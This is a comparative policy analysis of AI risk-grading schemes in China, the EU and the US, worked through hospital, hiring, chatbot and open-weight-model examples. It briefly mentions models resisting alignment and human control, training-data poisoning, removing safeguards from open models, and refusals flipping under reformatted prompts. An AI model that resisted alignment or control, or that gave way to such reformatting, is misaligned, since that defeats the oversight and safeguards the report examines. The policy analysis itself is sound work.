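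The numbers in this example, the method of combining them and the cut-offs between levels are hypothetical. Only the five domains, the names of the levels and the rule of taking the highest result come from the draft. In the example, assessors score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 each and multiply the two scores. A product of 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 general, 9 to 12 relatively serious, 13 to 19 major and 20 to 25 extraordinarily major.

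Patients send 1,000 urgent messages a year. The agent mistakes 12 of them for routine questions and answers them itself, so about one patient a month waits too long for care. The assessors give this a likelihood of 4. A delay could kill the patient, but it affects one person at a time, so they give it a severity of 4 and reserve 5 for mass casualties.

| Risk domain | Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Level |
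|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker uses the agent's access to shut down the booking system | 2 | 4 | 8 | General |
| Information | The agent sends one patient's records to another | 2 | 3 | 6 | General |
| Physical world | The agent answers an urgent message and no nurse sees it | 4 | 4 | 16 | Major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Nurses get worse at judging urgency | 2 | 2 | 4 | Low |
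| Ethics | Patients who write in a second language wait longer | 3 | 2 | 6 | General |

The highest score is 16, so the agent's grade is "major".

To lower the grade, the hospital has to reduce the number of urgent messages it misses. It could have a nurse read every message that the agent classifies as routine before a reply goes out. If nurses catch nine out of ten mistakes, the hospital will miss about one urgent message a year instead of 12. The assessors might then lower the likelihood from 4 to 2, which would bring the score down to 8. No other domain scores higher, so the agent would drop two levels to "general".

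Better protection for patient records might halve the likelihood of a leak and bring that score down from 6 to 3, but the agent would still be "major" because of the missed messages.

The new grade depends on the nurses reading the messages. A nurse who has approved 300 correct replies in a row may stop checking carefully, and the risk would then return without any change to the software. The hospital would notice only if it kept counting mistakes after launch.

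China Briefing advises companies to design products and human oversight around a target level from the start, because changing a live application costs far more. This could make products safer, but it could also encourage the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn of in the EU, especially since developers and operators do their own grading.

### Taking the highest result or an average

The average of the agent's five original scores is 8, which would make it "general" without any changes. Its better results on privacy and ethics would offset its failures with patients. A supplier could lower the average to 4, or "low", by listing ten extra trivial risks with a score of 2 each. Under the draft's rule, adding trivial risks doesn't change the grade.

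The draft's rule also has disadvantages. An application that scores 16 in all five domains gets the same grade as one that scores 16 in only one, although it can hurt people in more ways. The rule also makes a single error matter more. If an application is truly "general" in every domain, and assessors have an independent 10 percent chance of grading each domain too high, the chance that the overall grade is too high is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Regulators may accept this because a grade that is too high usually does less damage than one that is too low, but companies would pay for the extra precautions.

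Some Chinese researchers prefer weighted averages. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, propose a method for grading the risks of large language models, the kind behind chatbots. They score five properties of a risk from 1 to 9 and combine them as follows:

- impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users
- likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

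Reproducibility is how reliably the problem recurs, exploitability is how easily someone can trigger it, and discoverability is how easily people can spot it. A table then converts impact and likelihood into a high, medium or low grade.

Jia and colleagues test the method on a search engine's chatbot that answered 500 questions about common prescription drugs. Only 54 percent of its answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22 percent could lead to serious harm or death. They give both damage and affected users a 9, so the impact is also 9. The other three properties score 7, 8 and 6, which makes the likelihood 7.2. The resulting grade is high risk.

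The method is more lenient toward severe harm when it affects few people. A fault that could kill but reached hardly anyone would score 9 for damage and 1 for affected users, and its impact would fall to 5.8. That may suit a regulator who wants to start with the most widely used products, but it is less reassuring for patients at a small hospital.

Jia and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their scale because they think these risks combine very low probability with extreme impact and need separate assessment by experts. Multiplying likelihood by severity also handles such risks poorly. An AI system with the lowest likelihood of helping someone start an epidemic would score 1 × 5 = 5 in the hospital's scheme and be graded "general", well below the triage agent. Taking the highest score across domains doesn't solve this, because the low likelihood has already reduced the score within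 the risk's own domain. TC260 could avoid the problem by assigning a high level to any risk of mass casualties, however unlikely.

### What a grade triggers today

At present, a grade under the draft has no legal effect. Even the final version would probably be a recommended standard, since national standards of this type usually are, according to China Briefing. If a hospital graded its agent "major", that grade would not require the hospital to file the agent or have it tested. Filing still depends on whether a service can influence public opinion or mobilize people.

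Buyers may require conformity with the standard before regulators do. China Briefing expects state-owned enterprises and companies in regulated sectors to ask for it in their tenders, and expects testing and certification companies to get more business. Intermediaries reportedly already charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to help with one generative AI filing.

An industry standard that took effect on November 1, 2026 sets another group of AI risk grades. Song (2026) describes it in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, an article for Yicai. The standard grades each risk as low, medium, high or severe. A risk of a small financial loss to an organization is low, while a risk of halting its key business or leaking critical data is severe. Companies must also treat any unacceptable risk as a "hidden danger" and rank it again as general, moderate or major. The China Academy of Information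 and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute that led the work, plans trials in finance and healthcare.

A third scale runs in the opposite direction. 新华网's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) describes a guide to AI assistants that the state news website and CAICT published in June 2026. Its levels, L1 to L5, measure how well an assistant can protect itself and its users. L5 is the most secure assistant, while level 5 in TC260's draft is the most dangerous application. The two scales could be used together, since a hospital with a high-risk use could look for an assistant with a high security level. But a buyer who hears only that a product is "level 5" could mistake a high risk rating for a high security rating, or the reverse.

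### Rules for finance, healthcare and education

Sector regulators could give the levels more practical meaning. On July 18, 2026, three days after the draft came out, members of TC260's working group on AI safety voted on six guidance documents. These cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services, according to *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina. The group also discussed a national standard on basic safety requirements for agents, which, unlike the guidance documents, would be mandatory for companies.

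Some of the sectors' institutions are already involved in this work. Two large state-owned banks and centers under the National Health Commission and the Ministry of Education helped write TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a January draft guide to the safe use of AI.

The June guide to AI assistants shows what sector rules could look like. In finance, a person must review any operation that moves money, and the company must be able to trace each transaction. In healthcare, an assistant's advice may not replace a licensed doctor's, and patients' data must be strictly isolated. These requirements apply to everyone in the sector, whatever grade a product would get.

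Guo and Feng (2026) write in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系* that China has no uniform national rules for classifying and grading AI in basic education. Local authorities apply different standards, and some schools ban AI to avoid the risk. Guo and Feng want a national catalog that sets out where schools may use AI at each risk level, what a product must do to qualify and how closely officials should supervise it.

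Letting each sector adapt the levels could make grades hard to compare across sectors. A bank may measure severity in lost money and a hospital in injured patients, so unless regulators coordinate, "major" could mean something much worse in one sector than in another. A hospital could still use the grades to compare two triage agents, but they would be less useful to a national official deciding which of China's AI systems need attention first.

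### The May 2026 policy on agents

On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued a policy on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a translation. The policy calls for grading by application scenario and potential impact but describes only two broad groups.

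The CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide which uses of agents are allowed in sensitive sectors and key industries. They can also require filing, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies mainly on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. It also supports mandatory standards in areas such as healthcare and transportation.

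These groups don't correspond exactly to the draft's five levels. If nurses checked the triage agent's replies, its grade would fall from "major" to "general", but it would still work in healthcare and could still need filing and testing. A game character that pushed lonely teenagers to spend money might get a high grade for its effects on cognition, yet count as entertainment. The policy tells regulators to guard against addiction and emotional dependence among minors, so they would have grounds to treat the game more strictly.

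The policy also asks for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorization, and decisions that it may make alone. Users must keep the final say. At the hospital, the agent could rank messages on its own but need a nurse's approval to send a reply. The hospital would also have to decide whether "the user" is the nurse or the patient, since the two may disagree about whether a message is urgent.

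### Legislation

China Briefing suggests that higher grades could later bring stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements. China would need binding rules to impose them. It dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda and has relied on trials, standards and narrower rules instead.

In Geopolitechs' translation, the May 2026 policy calls for faster research into regulations on agents and for security standards that cover their full life cycle, from development to maintenance. A regulation could specify which duties begin at each level. Life-cycle standards could also cover agents before their release. The July draft grades applications, and a powerful agent that a company is still testing in its own laboratory may have no application to grade.

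## The Global AI Governance Initiative and the texts that followed

Chinese leaders have also asked other countries to classify and grade AI. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. Three months earlier, Chinese regulators had promised to grade generative AI at home. Some later texts repeat the idea in weaker language.

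### The grading clause

The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for a system of testing and assessment based on risk levels, "agile governance", and "tiered and category-based management". The last phrase is *fenlei fenji* with its halves reversed. Digital Watch translated the same four characters in the 2023 generative AI measures as "classified and graded", so English readers could easily miss that China was proposing its domestic practice to the world.

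Agile governance means changing the rules quickly as the technology changes. Guo and Feng, who cite the clause in their argument for grading AI in schools, describe a loop of monitoring, warning, response and revision. Technical documents suit this approach because TC260 can revise a document every year. The EU AI Act suits it less well because even postponing the high-risk duties required a new regulation.

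The clause on testing by risk level leaves open whether regulators would grade systems first and test the riskier ones more rigorously, or test every system and use the results to grade it. The order matters most for new models, because a developer who grades first may grade a model too low and skip the test that would have revealed a dangerous ability.

The clause creates no obligations. China introduces its proposals with "we would like to suggest", and the clause has no levels, criteria, deadline or supervising body, so a regulator could not use it to grade an AI system. A foreign ministry spokesperson said, though, that the Initiative drew up blueprints for international rule-making, according to Xinhua's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023).

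The EU could say that its AI Act already satisfies the clause, and China could say the same of its filing procedure. One country could put a chatbot that discusses politics at its highest risk level and another at its lowest, and both would be following the clause. The drafters probably intended this freedom, since another clause calls for full respect for differences between countries' policies.

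China issued the Initiative in its own name, with no other signatories. The United Nations circulated it as General Assembly document A/78/565, which does not imply endorsement. Two years later, China (2025) submitted the text again, this time to a UN commission on science and technology, with a cover page attributing the views to the contributor alone.

The Initiative may have had more effect inside China. SESEC reported that about two weeks after the launch, Gao Lin, director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed at a TC260 event that standards writers use the Initiative as a guiding framework. TC260 published the first version of its Governance Framework ten months later.

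### Sovereignty, equal rights and trade barriers

Other clauses limit what shared grades could achieve. Under one, companies should obey the laws of the countries where they provide AI, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems". EU officials could easily accept the first half, since the EU AI Act binds foreign companies that sell in Europe. The second half is harder for a democracy to accept, because Chinese officials could use it to object to an American chatbot that criticized one-party rule, even if the chatbot was otherwise safe.

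Another clause gives all countries equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Suppose tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and every government gave it the highest risk grade. Governments could cite the grading clause to justify restricting the model, but any country that wanted to build its own could cite the equal-rights clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to acquire any. A treaty on catastrophic AI risk might also need unequal rights, which China's text rules out.

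China also used the Initiative to oppose "exclusive groups" that keep others from developing AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on advanced chip exports to China the day before Xi announced the Initiative, so no American official could endorse all of it without criticizing American policy.

The same paragraph calls for countries to release AI technologies as open source. TC260 has since warned, in version 3.0 of its framework, that users can remove the safeguards from open models. A grading system that accounted for this risk might rate some models too dangerous to release openly.

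### How the wording changed

| Text | Date | Wording on grading | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Carry it out, and test by risk level | Nobody; China's own proposal |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Explore it, and build a system for testing risks | Nobody; China released it as host |
| Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | July 17, 2026 | None | Nobody; a national leader's speech |
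| Chair's statement of the conference | July 2026 | Explore it | Nobody; issued in the chair's name |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | July 16, 2026 | Not among the organization's three priorities | 29 countries at the ceremony, more later |

China released the Action Plan at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan says to "explore" risk grading, where the Initiative said to "carry out" grading, so a government could say it had followed the plan after only discussing the idea. The plan also asked countries to share information about AI threats, which would be more useful for catastrophic risk than a common set of labels. Neither the United States nor any EU state signed the plan.

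Xi's speech opening the 2026 conference, published by China Daily as *Full text*, does not mention grading AI risks (Xi, 2026). It mentions "inherent and secondary risks", two of the three families in TC260's framework, and calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. It also calls for better measures against loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

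Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by this danger as AI safety researchers abroad do. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the same passage on risk, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching" national security. Ambassador Zheng had made the same complaint in London a year earlier, and it also fits American chip controls.

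The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reintroduced grading. Its seventh point includes Xi's list of monitoring and emergency measures and adds that countries should "explore tiered and category-based management". The statement omits the call for a testing system based on risk levels, which the Initiative had placed beside grading.

The statement is more specific about the most advanced models. It warns that they could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transportation, and asks leading companies to develop them prudently and guard against systemic risks. It also calls for global crisis management against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups. But it doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction, and it leaves out the Initiative's request that major countries be careful with military AI.

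China's complaints about trade are milder in the chair's statement, which calls for stable supply chains and fair competition but omits the Initiative's language about exclusive groups and coercive measures. The drafters may have wanted wording that more guests could accept. The statement also adds a condition on open source, which countries should now encourage "in a responsible manner".

A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, and attending the meeting doesn't commit a government to the text. More than 100 countries and international organizations sent representatives to the conference, and a Xinhua commentary said the statement won broad international support. The statement names the leaders who came but lists no endorsements by any country, including the United States and EU members.

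A week later, APEC (2026), whose members include the United States and China, encouraged "safety-first" AI development and policies that deal with risks. Those passages do not mention risk grades.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that no country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony a year later. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists senior officials from Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the other signatories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended but did not join on the UN's behalf.

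Eight more countries joined soon afterward. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the first 37 members, which include Brazil, South Africa, Vietnam and Iran. The United States, the EU states and Thailand are not on the list, although Thailand's prime minister attended the conference. Serbia and Georgia are members and also candidates for EU membership, so they would have to adopt the AI Act before they could join the EU.

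The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, 2026. According to Xinhua, a foreign ministry spokesman said three days later that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He said China was still working to get the organization running.

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The council can set up working groups, so it could ask one to draft common risk grades. WAICO's functions include harmonizing technical standards, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states.

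The organization's three priorities are helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Xinhua reported in July that membership would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That promise makes joining easier, but an organization that avoids constraining its members will have trouble stopping one of them from building a dangerous model.

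### International standards

Technical standards are a slower route to common rules. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) covers both domestic and international work on AI standards. By November 2026, China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 deal with general matters such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 with particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing.

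One country's experts may lead work on an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard by proposing and editing the text, but they don't dictate it, because experts from other countries comment on it and national standards institutes vote. American, European and Chinese experts all work on ISO's AI committee, whereas WAICO has no American or EU members so far.

The project closest to risk grading is a guideline on the risks of generative AI. China's market regulator says it developed the guideline with several other countries and calls it the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. Xinhua does not name those countries, so it is unclear whether American or European bodies support the guideline. The regulator presents it as a response to common problems such as deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which someone corrupts a model through its training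 data. The regulator's examples do not include AI helping people make weapons or escaping human control.

If a later version included a shared test for deepfakes, a developer in Shanghai and one in California could both run it and compare results, even if their governments disagreed about which score was acceptable. The chair's statement goes further and calls for countries to recognize each other's standards. That would require regulators to trust tests run abroad, and American officials who suspect Chinese models of spreading propaganda might refuse.

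International standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist. Whoever leads the drafting of a standard can therefore influence later law in many countries.

### Common rules or influence

Chinese officials present this work as a search for common rules. Yao Xu of Fudan University argues that the chair's statement contains fifteen propositions, which together form a new framework for global AI governance, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026). Yao is the center's secretary-general, so this argument is close to the official view.

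China's actions at home are better evidence, since its regulators are trying to build the grading they recommend to others. Xiaomeng Lu of the consulting firm Eurasia Group says in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches. They saw the dangers of advanced models as distant while Chinese models lagged, and have paid more attention now that these models are near the frontier. Lu considers AI safety one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests may begin to overlap, but isn't sure whether the leaders' increased attention is strategic or opportunistic.

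Other analysts see a bid for influence. Asia Pacific Initiative's *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* (2023) groups the AI initiative with three earlier ones on development, security and civilization, all meant to advance a world order led by China. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, describes Xi's speech as diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance in AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the AI rivalry between China and the United States to the Cold War.

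Xi's offers to developing countries support this reading. In the speech, he promised them 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centers with six regional groups, including the African Union, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. An official who trains on Chinese models may later buy them and copy the standards that come with them. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China calls WAICO a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. But Schaefer also notes that China's earlier organizations for governing technology have not been very successful, and wants to see broader membership before concluding that WAICO is gaining ground.

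China could want both common rules and influence, just as EU lawmakers hope other countries will copy the AI Act. But the desire for influence explains more of what China has done so far. WAICO's priorities and Xi's promises are mostly about training and technology, while the grading clause is now only a suggestion that countries explore the idea. Xi's words about loss of control fit better with a desire for common rules, though China gave up little by saying them. It would give up more by offering to exchange test results on its most capable models, because other governments would learn what those models can do.

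## Three systems graded under every scheme

The same AI system can be near the top of one government's scale and missing from another's. Take three hypothetical systems:

- a hiring tool that scores CVs for one company, which gets 5,000 applications a year and has recruiters read only the highest-scoring ones
- a public chatbot with 50 million users that answers political questions, using a model that its developer trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations
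- an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, gives beginners help with biological weapons that they could not find in public sources, and is not yet in any product

The developers of both models have more than $500 million in annual revenue and plan to offer them in the EU, the United States and China.

### The hiring tool

The EU AI Act puts the hiring tool in the high-risk tier because Annex III lists software that ranks job applicants. The tool profiles people, so its provider can't use the exception in Article 6(3). The high-risk duties will apply to a new tool like this from December 2027. The tier doesn't depend on how many employers use the tool. If the tool also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the act would probably ban it.

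Many real systems are harder to place. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites a study in which the appliedAI Institute for Europe assessed more than 100 AI systems. The institute classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and could not tell which the other 40 percent were. The study predates the final text of the EU AI Act, so the shares may be different now.

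NIST's framework gives the tool no grade. The company would probably rank it high on its own list of risks, because the tool's scores affect people and it uses their personal data.

California's law on frontier models doesn't cover the hiring tool, and neither do the similar laws in New York and Illinois. Unfair rejections don't kill or injure anyone or destroy property, so even a million of them would not legally count as a catastrophe. The company still has to obey discrimination law, and some states have separate rules for hiring software.

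In China, the company doesn't have to file the tool, because the public can't use it. A jobs website that ranked applicants for many employers might have to follow the 2022 algorithm rules. If an automated decision has a major effect on applicants' rights, the Personal Information Protection Law lets them ask for an explanation and refuse the decision if a machine made it alone.

The tool's grade under China's draft standard is uncertain because two careful assessors could easily disagree about how severe the harm is. In the hospital example, assessors scored likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplied them. Suppose assessors using this method think the tool will probably disadvantage older applicants, and give this a likelihood of 4. If they rate the loss of a fair chance at a job as 2 for severity, the score is 8 and the tool is "general". A severity of 3 brings the score to 12 and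 makes the tool "relatively serious".

### The political chatbot

Under the EU act, the chatbot has to tell users that it is AI and mark its output as AI-generated. Answering political questions doesn't make it high-risk, because the relevant entry in Annex III covers AI intended to influence elections or voting, and a general chatbot isn't intended for that. If a party adapted it to win over voters, that version would be high-risk.

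The act regulates the underlying model separately. Training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the EU presumes it poses systemic risk. The developer must assess large-scale dangers, which under the Code of Practice include harmful manipulation. An ordinary wrong answer about a politician wouldn't change the tier of the chatbot or the model.

NIST again leaves the decision to the company, although the Generative AI Profile lists information integrity as a risk. California's law doesn't apply because the model is below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the model were above it, the developer would have to publish its plans for preventing catastrophes but not for how the model answers political questions.

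China is much stricter with the chatbot. Because the chatbot can shape public opinion and runs on its developer's own model, the company has to pass a security assessment and complete a national filing, normally before launch. The other two systems, in their present form, would not need a filing.

A model that passes the Chinese standard's refusal test might fail if the questions were formatted differently. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after small changes in formatting. Under the standard's appendix, a model should refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it is not supposed to answer. A model that refused 290 would pass, but if a different format turned 5 percent of those refusals into answers, it would refuse only about 275 and fail.

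The chatbot's grade under the draft standard depends on how assessors view political harm. China's standard on AI security incidents places large-scale misinformation that threatens national security at its most serious level. An assessor who followed it might multiply a severity of 5 by a likelihood of 3 to get 15, or "major". One who considered only everyday factual mistakes might score severity at 2 with the same likelihood, to get 6, or "general". The large number of users is a reason to choose the higher grade.

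### The open-weight model

A model can be dangerous before anyone builds a product with it, so this example tests whether a scheme has a gap before deployment.

The EU act covers the model through its systemic-risk rules. The developer had to notify the Commission that the model had crossed the compute threshold, so the Commission should know about the model before its release. The act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. It is uncertain whether these duties would apply if the developer used the model only for its own research and never offered it in the EU, because the act mainly covers models on the EU market.

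California's law also covers the model. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, and publishing the weights counts as deployment even without a product. The developer's duties start before release, because the developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

NIST's advice to stop development when catastrophic risks are present fits this model better than it fits the other two systems, but the developer decides whether to follow it.

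The model falls outside China's binding AI rules. The 2023 measures don't apply to a developer that offers no service to the public, so the developer doesn't have to file. Whether they apply once the developer publishes the weights is less certain, because a file that people download and run themselves may not count as a service. If another company built a public chatbot on the model, that company would probably have to file or register it. Chinese authorities could still intervene under other laws, such as those on biosecurity and terrorism, but they wouldn't learn of the model through the filing procedure.

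The draft standard doesn't grade the model either, because it applies to developers and operators of AI applications, and this model has no application. TC260's Governance Framework does cover models at this stage, but only as advice. Version 3.0 includes separate guidelines for model developers, and 央广网 reports that companies should build safety into every step from design to retirement.

Chinese experts also study risks in models themselves. AI Safety in China describes a report by CAICT, the government research institute, that highlights two of these "frontier risks". One is that models resist alignment, the training meant to make them follow human intentions, and the other is that AI develops self-awareness. Neither would cover misuse, such as a terrorist getting help from a model that follows instructions.

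Whether the other schemes cover a dangerous model depends partly on the compute used to train it. A more efficient developer might train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. California's law wouldn't cover that model, but the EU would still presume that it posed systemic risk. At 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the EU wouldn't presume this, and the Commission would have to find out about the danger and designate the model as posing systemic risk.

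None of these schemes forbids the developer outright from publishing the weights. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. The duties that apply before release therefore matter most for an open-weight model.

### The results side by side

A question mark means that the result is uncertain.

| Scheme | Hiring tool | Political chatbot | Open-weight model |
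|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Transparency duties; systemic risk for the model | Systemic risk (? if never offered in the EU) |
| NIST framework | No grade; probably a high priority (?) | No grade; the company decides | No grade; advice to stop if the risk is catastrophic |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with a catastrophic risk |
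| China's 2023 rules | Not covered | Assessment and national filing | Not covered before release (? afterward) |
| China's draft standard | General or relatively serious (?) | General to major (?) | No grade without an application |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

Only the EU AI Act imposes binding duties on all three systems, although those for the hiring tool have not yet taken effect. California's law covers only the open-weight model, and China's filing procedure covers only the chatbot.

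The schemes differ partly because they grade different things. They also give priority to different harms.

| Scheme | What receives the grade | Harms that count most | Who decides | What follows | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A use or a general-purpose model | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Lawmakers for uses; largely developers for dangerous capabilities | Bans, duties and fines | Amended in July 2026 |
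| NIST framework | Risks in an organization's own systems | Those the organization finds most serious | The organization | No legal duty | 2023 text; revision in progress |
| California SB 53 | A model and its developer | Mass casualties and losses above $1 billion | Lawmakers set the threshold; developers assess the risk | Publication, incident reports and fines | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |
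| China's 2023 rules | A public service | Political content and public order, but also discrimination and privacy | The CAC, after the company tests itself | Filing | Companies update test questions monthly |
| China's draft standard | An application | Harms in five domains, including the physical world and ethics | Developers and operators | No legal duty yet | Companies regrade applications that change |
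| China's Framework 3.0 | A risk, by setting, intelligence and scale | From individual rights to human survival | Sector regulators can adapt the levels | No legal duty | New version every September |

NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity (2026) does use ranks, giving security tasks one of three priority levels. The levels rank the work an organization should do, so they wouldn't put the chatbot above or below the hiring tool. People who commented on the draft found the levels unclear, and some asked for a fourth.

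Governments leave more of the judgment to developers as the possible harm gets worse. This may be unavoidable, since developers know their models best, but they also lose money if a test result delays a release.

Outside testing could reduce that conflict of interest. But Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025 that the science of measuring AI risks was still immature everywhere, and that China's system for evaluating the most advanced models lagged behind the American one. Even if China had required a grade for the open-weight model, its regulators might have had trouble checking the grade.

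The most frequently revised documents tend to have the least legal force. In an interview carried by 杭州网, Wen Yuheng described the yearly versions of China's framework as progress in small, quick steps. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC had not rushed to add to its binding rules on generative AI, and had instead kept its influence through these yearly updates. The CAC has since issued binding rules on human-like AI services, but they would cover the open-weight model only if someone used it in such a service. A new danger can therefore enter the Chinese framework within a year without creating any duty to deal with it. In the EU, lawmakers needed a new regulation to add one ban, but companies now have to obey that ban.

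### The top of each scale

The EU's prohibited tier is the only top level that means a ban. It covers uses that lawmakers consider unacceptable, such as emotion recognition at work. The open-weight model is instead at the top of a separate scale for systemic risk, and its developer may still release it if the developer meets its duties.

The EU's maximum fines don't rise with the number of possible deaths either. For a large company, the maximum fine for using AI to read employees' emotions is more than twice the maximum for failing to assess whether a model helps people make biological weapons. One likely reason is that lawmakers saw little value in the uses they banned, such as reading employees' emotions, while a model with dangerous knowledge may also help doctors and chemists. A company can also tell more easily whether it has broken a ban than whether it has assessed a risk well enough.

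California's threshold is the most precise, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, but it measures only severity.

China's highest grade, "extraordinarily major", has no published casualty figure for AI and no legal effect. China's closest equivalent to the EU's ban is probably a rejected filing, which can keep a public chatbot off the market whatever its grade.

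Even if Chinese assessors used the figures in the 2007 regulation on workplace accidents, their top grade wouldn't match California's threshold. That regulation classes an accident as "extraordinarily major" if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100, or causes direct losses of at least 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

| Hypothetical incident | California's threshold | Chinese accident scale |
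|---|---|---|
| 40 deaths, no injuries | Below | Extraordinarily major |
| 60 serious injuries, no deaths | Above | Major |
| $100 million in damage, nobody hurt | Below | Extraordinarily major |

Neither scale is consistently stricter, so an agreement to report "catastrophic" incidents would need its own figures for what counts as catastrophic. Otherwise, each country could leave out events that the other expected to hear about.

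An unlikely catastrophe could also fall short of the draft's top grade if assessors multiplied likelihood by severity, as in the hospital example. A chatbot built on the open-weight model might score 5 for severity but only 2 for the likelihood that someone succeeds in making a weapon, which would make it "relatively serious".

### Published comparisons

The EU's tiers don't correspond closely to China's five levels, though some comparisons suggest they do. The hiring tool is high-risk in the EU but could be only "general" in China. Readers might still take "high-risk" and "major" as rough equivalents from a blog post by ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, which puts the two lists side by side in a table. The Chinese framework that the post describes is not binding, although ISACA writes that China requires security assessments and audits according to the risk level.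 The chatbot needs an assessment whatever its grade, because it can influence opinion.

China Briefing is more careful. It warns companies not to assume the two systems are equivalent, but suggests they may still be able to reuse risk registers, impact assessments and monitoring systems from their EU work. The hiring tool's provider could use the same bias tests for the EU's documentation and for the ethics part of the Chinese assessment, even if the two systems grade the tool differently.

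The filing results support Levy and Perl's view that China puts political discourse first, but the draft standard could give the hiring tool a higher grade than a chatbot with few users.

Levy and Perl also argue that no major framework defines acceptable risk in numbers. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The comparison is fair for the most serious harms from all three systems. But China's generative AI standard requires at least 90 percent of the chatbot's sampled answers to be acceptable. This limits the share of bad answers rather than the harm they do, and it is much looser than the aviation limit.

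Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, compares whole political models, calling the EU's approach rights-based, the American one market-driven and the Chinese one state-centric. These labels fit the hiring tool and the chatbot fairly well. They fit the open-weight model badly, because an American state regulates it while China's binding AI rules leave it to its developer. Du analyzed documents from 2017 to 2024, before California passed its law. Binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of the regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents, but that figure can't show which systems the legislation covers.

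Al-Maamari describes China's approach as centralized, which is true of the chatbot's filing. But under the draft standard, developers and operators would grade their own applications, and sector regulators may adapt the levels. In this respect the draft is closer to NIST's method than to the filing procedure. Sheehan and Singer also compare the Governance Framework to NIST's, because both offer guidance rather than regulation.

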